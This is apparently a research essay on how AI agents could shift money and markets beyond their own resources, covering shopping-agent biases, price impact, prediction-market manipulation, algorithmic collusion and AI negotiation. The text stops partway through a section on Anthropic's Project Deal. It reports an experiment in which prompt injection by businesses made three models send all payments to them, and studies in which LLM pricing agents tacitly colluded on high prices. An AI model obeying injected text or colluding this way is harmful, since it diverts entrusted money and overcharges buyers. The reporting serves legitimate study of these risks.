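Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, worries that agents could cause an "agentic bank run" by moving customers' deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A household with $10,000 in checking would gain about $390 a year by moving it to an account that pays 4 percent. If agents did this for a million such households, $10 billion would leave the banks that had been using it to fund loans. National Law Review mentions an estimate that such a run could cost banks $47 billion a year.

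Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the idea "completely overdone", according to Pan, because anyone can already open a high-interest account online quickly. So a lack of access to better rates isn't what keeps deposits in place. Agents would remove the obstacle if customers stay because comparing accounts and moving money is a nuisance, but will change much less if customers stay because they trust their bank or don't want to hand over their finances. In either case, agents can't move the deposits while banks block the agents' access.

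The accounts in this example move together because the same advice is right for all of them. The same thing can happen when the advice is wrong. Suppose agents spend $1,000 for each of a million people, and in every account a random error sends $100 too much or too little to some brand. The errors mostly cancel, and the typical net error grows only with the square root of the number of accounts:

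$100 × √1,000,000 = $100,000

If the error is only $10 per account but always favours the same brand, the total is $10 × 1,000,000, or $10 million. That is a hundred times the earlier total, even though each error is a tenth as large. The accounts hold $1 billion between them, so the effect claim still stands, but examining any single budget would not reveal the $10 million shift.

Agents are more likely to make the same errors if most of them run on the same model. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) argues that the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for the underlying models if successful agent providers have to build their own models. The paper also distinguishes agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform supplies. A platform has an incentive to make its agent favour its own products, which would let it steer how users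 spend their money. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (LaMontagne) notes that most users would not realise the agent's choices were limited from the start.

All of this can happen without anyone controlling the combined sum. Each copy of the model has one user's budget and follows that user's instructions. The company that supplies the model comes closest to directing the total, since a single update can change the choices every copy makes. The influence is largely the company's if it introduces a bias on purpose. A bias that arises by accident in training still shifts money, but nobody has decided where it should go.

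### What shopping agents do in experiments

Researchers have found shared biases of this kind in simulated shops. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and had agents running on several leading models choose products. They randomized the products' prices, ratings, reviews, labels and positions on the page to tell which of these caused the agents' choices.

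All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to pick ones the platform endorsed. For some types of product, demand was concentrated on a few items, and these often differed between models. A change in which model most shoppers use could therefore move sales from one seller to another even if no shopper's tastes changed. Sellers could also gain market share by adjusting a product description to suit the AI buyers.

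Microsoft researchers studied a whole market of agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In their main experiments, 100 customer agents sought restaurant meals or home repairs from 300 business agents, which answered enquiries and made offers. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

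Suppose a million shoppers each spend $50 with one of two equally good sellers. Without any bias, each seller would take in about $25 million. If the shoppers' agents choose the faster seller ten times as often as the slower one, the faster seller takes in about $45.5 million and the slower one about $4.5 million, even though no agent controls more than $50.

The researchers also had some of the businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Using *prompt injection*, text disguised as an instruction to the agent, they got three of the models to send all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. So someone other than the money's owner or the agent's developer may direct entrusted money, and an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others with similar instructions.

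Both experiments used simulated money and 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. These particular biases may have disappeared, but the differences between models suggest that such preferences come from details of training, and new models may well have others.

### Can owners take the money back?

The natural objection to counting entrusted money is that an agent keeps it only as long as the owner allows. Clients leave a fund manager who performs badly, and a user can delete a shopping agent that overspends. Counting this money would then exaggerate an agent's power, because an agent that used it against its owners' wishes would soon lose it. The banks' response to Muse supports this objection, since they cut agents off from millions of accounts within weeks and did not need the account holders' agreement.

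An agent's power over entrusted money does depend on trust, as the objection says, but trust restrains the agent only if owners notice what it is doing. In the earlier example, each shopper had $10 out of $1,000 diverted to the wrong brand. If checking the purchases takes half an hour, most people will reasonably not bother, and $10 million can be diverted without a complaint. Detailed records would help, but when an agent uses its customer's password, the bank's records don't distinguish its transactions from the customer's.

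An owner who notices may still find it hard to shut the agent out. National Law Review advises banks to record which agent's access a customer wants to revoke, and be ready to change the login details and reset the registered devices. If the customer only tells the agent to stop, the agent still has a working password.

Owners also have to act together when the power comes from many small holdings. An investor with $10,000 in a $1 trillion fund owns one hundred-millionth of it, and selling would make no visible difference to how the fund votes. Investors who disliked an AI system's voting record could discipline the manager only if many of them left at about the same time. Each would have to find another fund, and possibly pay tax on the sale, even though one investor's leaving would not affect the outcome.

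Withdrawing the money also does not undo what the agent has already done with it, and a sudden withdrawal can cause further damage. Archegos's banks were free to cut off its credit at any time, and when they did, most of the $100 billion disappeared.

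## Effects larger than the money spent

The effect claim already counts everything an agent commands, including loans and clients' money, so these aren't counterexamples. A counterexample would be an agent that causes gains and losses for other people totaling more than all the resources it commands. Whether an ordinary trade can do this depends on how one counts price changes, but inventions, news and publicity can do it under almost any method of counting.

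### The square-root law

When someone buys a lot of a stock, the price rises, but a tenfold larger order doesn't raise it ten times as far. People who study trading data call the pattern the *square-root law*:

price change in percent ≈ daily volatility × √(amount traded ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a stock's price change over a day, and daily volume is the total amount of the stock traded in a day. If a stock has a daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the daily volume moves its price by about 2% × √0.01, or 0.2 percent. An order for 10 percent of the volume moves it by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6 percent. The larger order costs ten times as much but moves the price only about three times as far, so the smaller order has about three times the effect per dollar.

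One explanation is the theory of latent liquidity, which Bouchaud (2021) uses in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* to link single orders to the value of whole companies. Few people are willing to sell just above the current price, and more become willing as the price climbs. If the quantity on offer grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, a buyer has to buy four times as much to push the price twice as far, so the first dollars spent move the price the most.

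Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019. Institutions usually split a large order into many small ones, so they treated an unbroken run of purchases (or of sales) by one account as a single order. They estimated the power of order size that best fitted the price change, which would be 0.5 for an exact square root. The average was 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. The same method also gave an average of 0.489 on simulated prices that obeyed the law exactly, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. The formula above also leaves out a constant that averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks. Including it would change the 0.2 percent in the example to 0.17 percent.

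An agent can't multiply its effect by splitting its order, because the law applies to the whole order. The law also can't hold for the very smallest orders, because the effect per dollar would grow without limit as the order shrank. Sato and Kanazawa expect the price impact of these orders to be proportional to their size.

### Market value and real transfers

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, its shares have the same 2 percent volatility, and investors trade $50 million of them a day. An agent that buys $500,000 of shares raises the price by 0.2 percent, adding $20 million to the company's market value, or forty times what it spent. If it spent $5 million, it would add about $63 million, or about thirteen times its spending.

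This refutes the effect claim only if a rise in market value counts as a gain. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares, although only a few shares traded at that price. Nobody has paid the other shareholders $20 million, and the company has the same factories and staff as before. If all the shareholders tried to sell, they would push the price down by much more than 0.2 percent. Real resources move only if somebody acts on the new price, for example if the company issues shares at that price or a shareholder borrows against the higher value of their shares.

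The people who trade while the price is up do gain or lose. If all of the day's $50 million changed hands at a price 0.2 percent higher, the buyers would pay the sellers $100,000 more. The buyers' loss and the sellers' gain would add up to $200,000, well below the agent's $500,000. But if the price stayed up and each day brought new buyers who meant to keep their shares, the total would reach $600,000 on the third day. A trade can therefore be a counterexample to the effect claim even on this stricter count, provided that its price impact lasts.

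The agent also hasn't used up its $500,000, since it holds shares that it can sell. If the price follows the square-root curve while the agent buys, the agent pays on average the original price plus two-thirds of the final rise, or about 0.13 percent more than the original price. If the price then falls back and the agent sells at the original level, it loses about $670 before fees.

### The inelastic-markets estimate

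Some economists think that buying stocks has a lasting effect on their prices. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into US stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. Most standard models predict an effect about a hundred times smaller, because they assume other investors will sell when stocks become expensive.

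Gabaix and Koijen argue that few large investors are free to do this. A fund that has promised to hold only stocks can't swap them for bonds, whatever the price. A fund that has promised to keep 80 percent of its money in stocks buys more of them when new money arrives. This pushes up the price, which makes the fund larger and leads it to buy still more. Hedge funds could in principle trade against these funds, but they hold less than 5 percent of the stock market and tend to cut their holdings in bad times.

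Measuring the effect is difficult because good economic news brings in money and raises prices at the same time. The two economists used quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 on what different groups of investors bought and sold. They removed the part of each group's purchases that common causes, such as GDP growth, could explain. Ideally, this left only the purchases each group made for its own reasons. They then weighted what was left by each group's size, added it up and measured how the market responded. This method, called *granular instrumental variables*, depends on some investors being so large that their private decisions move the whole market.

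The figure of 5 is very uncertain, and *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026) describes the size of the market-wide effect as controversial. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 8, depending on the specification. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) let each group respond to prices differently and found demand even less responsive. Its central estimate implies that a dollar adds about $20. Estimates for single companies are lower. *Granular Instrumental Variables* cites one study that found about $1.20 per dollar and another that found 30 to 50 cents. Lower estimates make sense here because investors exchange one company's shares for another's more readily than they exchange stocks for bonds.

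Other critics dispute how economists infer investors' behaviour from such data. *van Binsbergen David Opp (2026) MFA Discussion* puts the usual estimate for a single stock at about $2 per dollar and examines an argument by van Binsbergen, David and Opp that existing estimates are severely biased. An investor who expects a higher price to last has little reason to sell, and so may look indifferent to prices even when thinking carefully about what the share will sell for next year. This objection seems to be more about why prices move than how far they moved. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* (He, Kondor and Li, 2025) also finds a bias, but in its model the usual methods make investors look more responsive to prices than they are.

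If paper gains count, the effect claim fails if each dollar invested adds more than $1 of market value, and holds for the estimate of 30 to 50 cents. Bouchaud's theory puts the figure for a single company at about $1, with higher figures for volatile stocks and lower ones for heavily traded stocks. An agent might therefore add more market value per dollar by buying a volatile stock that few people trade. Nobody could check whether an agent investing $100,000 adds $500,000 to the value of the US stock market, because the market is worth tens of trillions of dollars and the estimates come from vastly larger flows.

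### Cheap bets on prediction markets

The price in a prediction market is also a forecast, so moving it may matter even if little money changes hands. In the Kelly model, a small trader could do little to move the price, but only because the other traders ignored it, and real traders may not ignore it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how easily prices could be manipulated on Manifold, a website where people bet in a currency called mana. Users couldn't exchange mana for dollars, but they could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity. The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and to lower it by 5 in another, and left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, or about $2.

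The bets were not based on any information, so well-informed traders should have reversed their effect, but they did so only in part. The gap between the markets the bets had raised and those they had lowered fell from 10 points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Prices recovered faster in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders another estimate to go by. Within a week, 47 percent of the gap closed in those markets, against 23 percent in the others, though a difference of that size could be chance. Markets with many traders also recovered faster than markets with few. In the researchers' simulations, prices never recovered if traders adopted the market price as their own belief. Even when traders ignored the price, it recovered by only about 40 percent in a market with eleven traders, because risk-averse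 people with limited money limit how much they bet against a price they think is wrong.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency worth about a dollar. They moved each price by 4 points with bets that averaged $15.72 and totaled $1,729.20. The prices seemed to recover faster this time, but the gap was still there six days later.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment, and the researchers excluded markets whose odds would have cost too much to move. Other traders' gains and losses must therefore have been tiny. The claim about the effect could be wrong only if someone outside the market relied on the odds for a bigger decision.

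A larger market costs much more to move. Wagers on the 2012 US presidential election at the exchange Intrade exceeded $230 million. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) describes an account, "Trader B", that bet on Mitt Romney throughout and lost $6.88 million. In the last two weeks, it supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney.

On Election Day, Trader B placed orders so large that Romney's odds on Intrade hardly fell below 30 percent, even as they dropped on the rival exchange Betfair. Trader B spent over $375,000 on this between 7:30 and 9 p.m. Other traders would have needed more than $100,000 to exhaust the orders, and nobody could transfer money to Intrade at short notice. When Trader B withdrew at 9 p.m., the price quickly fell to the Betfair level.

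Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may have wanted to lift donations and turnout for Romney, for a small fraction of the $2.6 billion the campaigns cost. They can't rule out that he simply thought Romney's chances were better than the odds. They doubt that any plan to help Romney worked, because anyone could look up the price on Betfair.

A $2 bet shifted a quiet market for two months, while $375,000 held a busy market for an hour and a half against incoming election results. The bets themselves are consistent with the effect claim, since the other traders could not win more from Trader B than he had bet. If the odds had changed donations or votes, the effect could have been much larger than his stake, but there is no evidence that they did.

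### Inventions

An agent that invents something useful can cause gains that it never pays for. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the value of new technology went to the businesses that introduced it, in the US nonfarm economy from 1948 to 2001. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, those businesses kept about 2.2 percent. That works out to about $44 in gains for other people for every dollar the innovators earned. Innovators captured around 7 percent at first, but their profits eroded as competitors caught up, while customers kept benefiting.

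Suppose an agent spends $100,000 on computing time and laboratory tests, finds a cheaper way to make paint and earns $200,000 from it. At Nordhaus's average rate, other people gain about $8.9 million, or 89 times what the agent spent. Factories need less labour and material to make the same paint and can use what they save for something else, so these gains don't depend on a market price that might fall back.

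Inventions vary widely around the average, with many earning nothing and a few earning fortunes. An agent's influence also depends on what would have happened without it. If a competitor would have found the same process a year later, the agent is responsible for only one year of the benefits. If the $8.9 million is spread evenly over fifteen years, one year is worth about $590,000, still nearly six times what the agent spent. The agent's effect would exceed its spending only if the competitor was more than about two months behind.

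Stock prices can be a poor guide to gains of this kind. In Nordhaus's example, internet companies would have had to keep 90 percent of the value they created to justify a $6 trillion rise in their market value, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion within three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, which cites Reuters data. The price of oil and the yield on US government bonds also fell. The agency denied the story at 1:12 p.m., according to the Associated Press (2013), and stock prices quickly recovered.

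The hackers relied on the AP's reputation and its nearly 2 million followers, and didn't need to buy shares. The same message from an unknown account would probably have changed nothing. About 4,000 people or programs had passed it on by the time Twitter suspended the AP's account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

Most of the $136.5 billion was a paper loss that disappeared within minutes. But anyone who sold during the plunge and didn't buy back before prices recovered lost money, and whoever bought from them gained it. If, for illustration, $1 billion of shares changed hands at prices half a percent too low, the sellers lost $5 million and the buyers gained $5 million. Even a hundredth of that volume would mean $100,000 in combined gains and losses from a message that cost nothing to send.

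It is unclear how much of the plunge people caused. Some traders blamed automatic trading, according to Daily Maverick. Gandel (2013) recalls in *Tweet Retreat* that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a year earlier that a fake story planted by hackers and repeated by bots would crash the market. Programs that trade on headlines react before anyone can check the facts, so a false report can move prices further before someone denies it when there are more of these programs.

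### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system to have had a large effect on a market is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey gave its own account on the social network X in June 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October somebody created GOAT, a cryptocurrency token named after a crude internet joke that the bot often repeated, and the bot endorsed the token. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that the token's market value reached $450 million.

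That is 9,000 times the grant, but the comparison is misleading in several ways. Truth Terminal did not spend the $50,000 to raise the price of GOAT. The $450 million is also a market value, so it overstates what buyers paid by an unknown amount. The bot's own gains were much smaller. Its public wallet held a little over $500,000 when GOAT was worth just under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

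The bot also did not control that money. DL News reports that Ayrey set up its bitcoin wallet, controlled its X account and monitored its posts, although he said he had deleted only two. IQ.wiki, a weaker source, quotes him as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. By the definitions used here, the funds were at most entrusted to the bot. It may not have been able to direct them at all, in which case its command was zero.

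People did much of the promotion. According to Helm, a journalist at The Information, the bot had only a few dozen followers until Andreessen began chatting with it in public. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes how users started posting at the bot in the hope of a reward when it mentioned a possible token in its talks with him. An anonymous developer made the token. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* cites Ayrey as saying that the bot often relied on human discretion. Andreessen denied having anything to do with GOAT or owning any of it.

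Truth Terminal shows that a program can draw money to an asset without spending any. We can't tell from this case how much of the $450 million was due to the bot's posts, its sponsor's fame, or the story that an AI had got rich, which traders repeated whether or not it was true.

### What remains of the effect claim

None of these cases contradicts the purchase claim, because Trader B paid for every contract, and neither the hackers nor Truth Terminal needed to buy anything.

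The effect claim is true only in the much narrower sense that an agent can't pay or lose more to others than it commands. Trader B's losing bets fit this version. But this version adds little to the purchase claim, because it leaves out the gains and losses of everyone who never dealt with the agent. When those are counted, a trade's effect can exceed the limit if its price impact lasts long enough, and the effect of a useful invention or a believable lie can exceed it many times over.

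An agent's influence is still limited by other people's resources. The false tweet could move only the money and shares that traders already had, and a cheaper way to make paint can save at most what people spend on paint. Estimating how much an agent could change without spending its own money would require knowing who listens to it or can use its ideas, and how much money those people control.

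### The people who reacted

The hackers' false tweet contributed to the plunge, even though other people sold the shares and someone who sold at 1:08 p.m. that day could have checked the news first. Similarly, buyers raised the price of GOAT, and the factories that adopt a new process produce the savings.

All of that is true, but it doesn't reduce the hackers' influence, which is a separate question from who deserves the blame. Without the tweet, hardly anyone would have sold at those prices. The sellers made a difference too, but as in the auction for a plot of land, several parties can each make the whole difference.

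The argument that other people's choices cancel an agent's influence would also wrongly imply that spending money gives the agent no influence over prices. When an agent places a large order, the price rises only because sellers choose to ask for more.

However, people's reactions are less dependable than purchases. An agent with $100,000 can buy $100,000 of shares today and do the same next week, but a second false report from the same account would meet more suspicion than the first. People might also have done much the same thing without the agent. Many buyers of GOAT were looking for a token to gamble on, and if Truth Terminal had not posted about it, they might well have bought another one. In that case, the bot mostly changed which token they bought, and its influence on the total amount they gambled was far smaller than $450 million.

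## Market power and bargaining power without wealth

A seller that raises its price usually loses customers to cheaper rivals. *Market power* is the ability to profitably keep a price above or below its competitive level, and a seller can have it even if it owns very little. An AI agent that sets a shop's prices, haggles for a buyer or chooses which sellers a buyer sees may therefore change what people pay without any money of its own.

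### The Lerner index

Economists often measure market power with an index that Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If a shop sells a lamp for $10 and one more lamp costs it $8, the index is 0.2. Under perfect competition, the price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero.

How high a seller can profitably push the index depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage of its sales that it loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. At the most profitable price,

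Lerner index = 1 ÷ elasticity

so an index of 0.2 implies an elasticity of 5. Suppose the shop sells 1,000 lamps and raises the price by 1 percent, or 10 cents. It earns about $100 more on the lamps it still sells. It also loses 5 percent of its sales, or 50 lamps that each earned $2, which costs it $100. The two cancel, so the shop has no reason to move from $10. If the elasticity were 3, it would lose only 30 lamps, worth $60, and would keep raising the price.

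Neither formula includes the seller's wealth. A shop with $5,000 in the bank and one with $5 billion would both charge $10 if they had the same costs and customers.

The customers' agents don't need wealth to change the price either. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could intensify competition because they can search with less effort than people. If agents got the lamp shop's customers to check more shops, and this raised the elasticity to 10, the shop's most profitable price would fall 11 percent, to $8 ÷ (1 − 1/10), or $8.89, even if the agents only made recommendations.

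A product can have a high index and still lose money. An extra copy of a computer game costs almost nothing to produce, so the game's index is close to 1, but many games never earn back their development costs.

### Entry, takeovers and price wars

The formula takes a seller's rivals as given, but wealth affects who those rivals are. For example, the more it costs to build a petrol station, the longer an existing station can charge a high price before a competitor opens across the road.

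A seller with enough money can also buy its rival. Suppose two competing shops on an island each earn $100,000 a year, and a single owner of both would earn $300,000. The first shop could buy the second for the equivalent of any amount less than $200,000 a year and still gain. But it would need the money up front, and a competition authority might block the purchase.

The *deep-pocket argument* is that a rich seller can also drive out a poorer one by cutting prices until the poorer one runs out of money. Suppose both sell at $1 a unit below cost. The large seller sells 400,000 units a month and the small one 100,000. If the small seller has $500,000, it lasts five months, and the large one loses $2 million in that time. A large seller with only $1.5 million would run out first, despite being three times as rich. The winner must then earn back its losses before someone else enters.

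A bank may refuse to lend a sound business enough to survive a price war, even though a rival who expected the loan wouldn't start one. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why. The bank can't verify what the business earned, so the owner could pocket the profit and report a bad year. To discourage this, the bank threatens to stop lending after bad results, which gives the rival a reason to cause them. A more forgiving loan would make a price war less tempting but would also make cheating easier.

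The theory might apply less strongly to an AI agent. If a lender can read every transaction in the agent's accounts, the agent can't easily hide its profit, and the lender has less reason to cut it off after a bad year. An agent that sells translations also has few fixed costs. Unlike an agent with a warehouse full of lamps, it could stop selling during a price war at little cost and return when prices recover, so the richer seller would have to keep its price low indefinitely to keep the agent out.

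Control of reserves matters more than ownership in a price war, because an agent that manages prices for a large retailer can use up the retailer's reserves for as long as the retailer lets it.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers can charge as much as a monopolist if none of them undercuts the others. When they all raise their prices, customers have nowhere cheaper to go, so each seller loses fewer sales than it would by raising its price alone. Explicit agreements to do this are generally illegal. In *tacit collusion*, each seller keeps its price high without an agreement because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't.

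*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn this. In its main simulations, two programs sold competing products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices, with only the previous period's prices as input. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each choice and updates it as results come in. The programs picked prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on what had worked. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

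If each seller had chosen its best price given the other's, both would have charged about 1.47, a Lerner index of 0.32. This is the competitive benchmark in these experiments, and it is above cost because the products differ slightly. A single owner of both products would have charged about 1.93, or 31 percent more, a Lerner index of 0.48. The programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a single owner would have made above the competitive benchmark.

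The programs also learned to retaliate. After one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits, or could not remember past prices, earned little extra profit, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

One criticism is that the programs learn too slowly to matter in practice. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,300 years at one price change a day or ten days at one a second. Another criticism, which Hadfield and Koh attribute to Abada and Lambin (2023), is that the programs may collude because they don't experiment enough, and that forcing them to explore moves prices towards the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found that switching to the best possible reply to the other program's strategy would usually have raised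 a trained program's profit by less than half a percent, so it seems unlikely that the programs were overlooking easy profits. Buyers pay the high price whether or not it results from too little experimentation, but if it does, it should fall once one seller experiments more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found collusion that seems to rest on a mistake. In their simulated financial market, several trading programs had information about an asset's value, and random orders from other traders partly hid each program's trades. The programs could earn more as a group if each traded cautiously, because large orders would push the price towards the asset's true value. According to Hadfield and Koh, the programs became cautious because, when random orders happened to make a large trade unprofitable, a program stopped making large trades and never learned that they were usually profitable. The programs'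 extra profit comes from other investors, who trade at less accurate prices.

### Language models as pricing managers

Large language models don't need a long training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in almost the same market for 300 periods at a time. Each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

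The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and noted that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets. The first set led to considerably higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

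To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding price wars is therefore part of the reason, but probably not all of it, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The paper's August 2026 version reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

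In most such experiments, every seller uses the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each company allowed, in markets with four sellers. The table shows the average price over the last 50 of 200 periods, the Lerner index it implies, and the share of the monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Lerner index | Share of extra profit |
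|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Four Claude agents | 1.91 | 0.48 | 79% |
| Four Gemini agents | 2.29 | 0.56 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 1.51 | 0.34 | 24% |
| Four GPT agents | 2.62 | 0.62 | −15% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.29 | 2% |

The GPT agents had the highest Lerner index but the lowest profit. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3, where most customers bought nothing. Those agents harmed buyers but did not have market power in the sense used here, because the high price did not increase their profit.

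A seller can greatly affect the price while a competitor gets the benefit. In the mixed markets, the agents that pushed prices up gained less than the ones that followed. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest opening price on average, then lowered their prices. The other sellers settled a few cents below them and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, a Gemini agent responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08, about what they would earn under competition.

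It isn't clear whether buyers are protected when sellers use a variety of models. Lee found no significant difference, on average, between markets with mixed models and markets with a single model. The market with one agent of each kind was worse for the sellers, but Lee made seven such comparisons, and the result could be due to chance once that is corrected for. Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold when sellers use different algorithms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, finds that differences in patience undermine collusion, because an impatient seller has more to gain from undercutting now.

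These simulated sellers kept prices high without having any wealth, but the experiments fixed the number of sellers. In a real market, a high price attracts new sellers, so it lasts only if something, often the cost of entry, keeps them out.

### German petrol stations

Real pricing software has had a measurable effect in at least one market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. There was no published list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four kinds of behaviour, including how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, according to a summary by two of the researchers,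 Clark and Ershov (2023).

Better-run stations might adopt software sooner and also earn more for other reasons, so the researchers compared stations by how many others of the same brand had adopted it. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters helps its stations pay for new technology. This method works only if the brand affects its stations' margins through the software alone. A brand that changed its wholesale prices at the same time could distort the result.

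Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but only at stations with competitors, whereas a program that just predicted demand better should also have helped stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40 percent. Adopters also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no more likely to follow an increase. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported gains of 9 percent in competitive markets and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

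The stations keep the extra margin. If a station sells 3 million litres a year and normally earns 8 cents on each, a 15 percent increase in margin is worth 36,000 euros a year. The software supplier could charge up to that much, although competing suppliers would normally push the fee down. The program owns nothing and controls only the price of the station's fuel. It earns the station more only because the station has a site that a competitor can't cheaply copy.

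Clark and Ershov note that the data don't show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, a single supplier could coordinate their prices, even by accident. In more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States accused RealPage, which develops pricing software for apartment buildings, of similar coordination.

Evidence on newer AI pricing tools is more limited. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms. Firms with growing markups may also be better able to afford such tools, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the tools caused the growth.

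### Patience at the bargaining table

In a negotiation, there may be no market price. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and *bargaining power* is the ability to get the larger part of the $30 difference. A buyer who has only $50 can't pay more than that, but having more than $70 doesn't directly change the price.

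Wealth can still matter through patience. In a model by Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If a deal keeps a fraction a of its value for the first party after one round, and a fraction b for the second, then

first party's share = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a × b)

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a sum. If each round of delay reduces the sum's value by 5 percent for both, the party that makes the first offer gets about 51 percent. If its own loss is only 1 percent a round while the other party's stays at 5, its share rises to 84 percent. Similarly, a seller who needs rent money by Friday is in a worse bargaining position than an equally skilled seller with savings.

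An owner can also give an agent patience that the owner lacks. Hadfield and Koh cite Thomas Schelling's argument that people can gain by delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives, typically someone less desperate to agree. A developer can choose an AI agent's goals fairly freely, which is easier than finding a human negotiator with exactly the right attitude. But if both sides choose stubborn agents, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

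### Anthropic's marketplace experiment

*Project Deal* (2026) is the AI company Anthropic's own account of a market in which agents had equal budgets but unequal ability. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week in the office chat system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

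The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because the assignment was random, the comparison doesn't depend on who had better things to sell.

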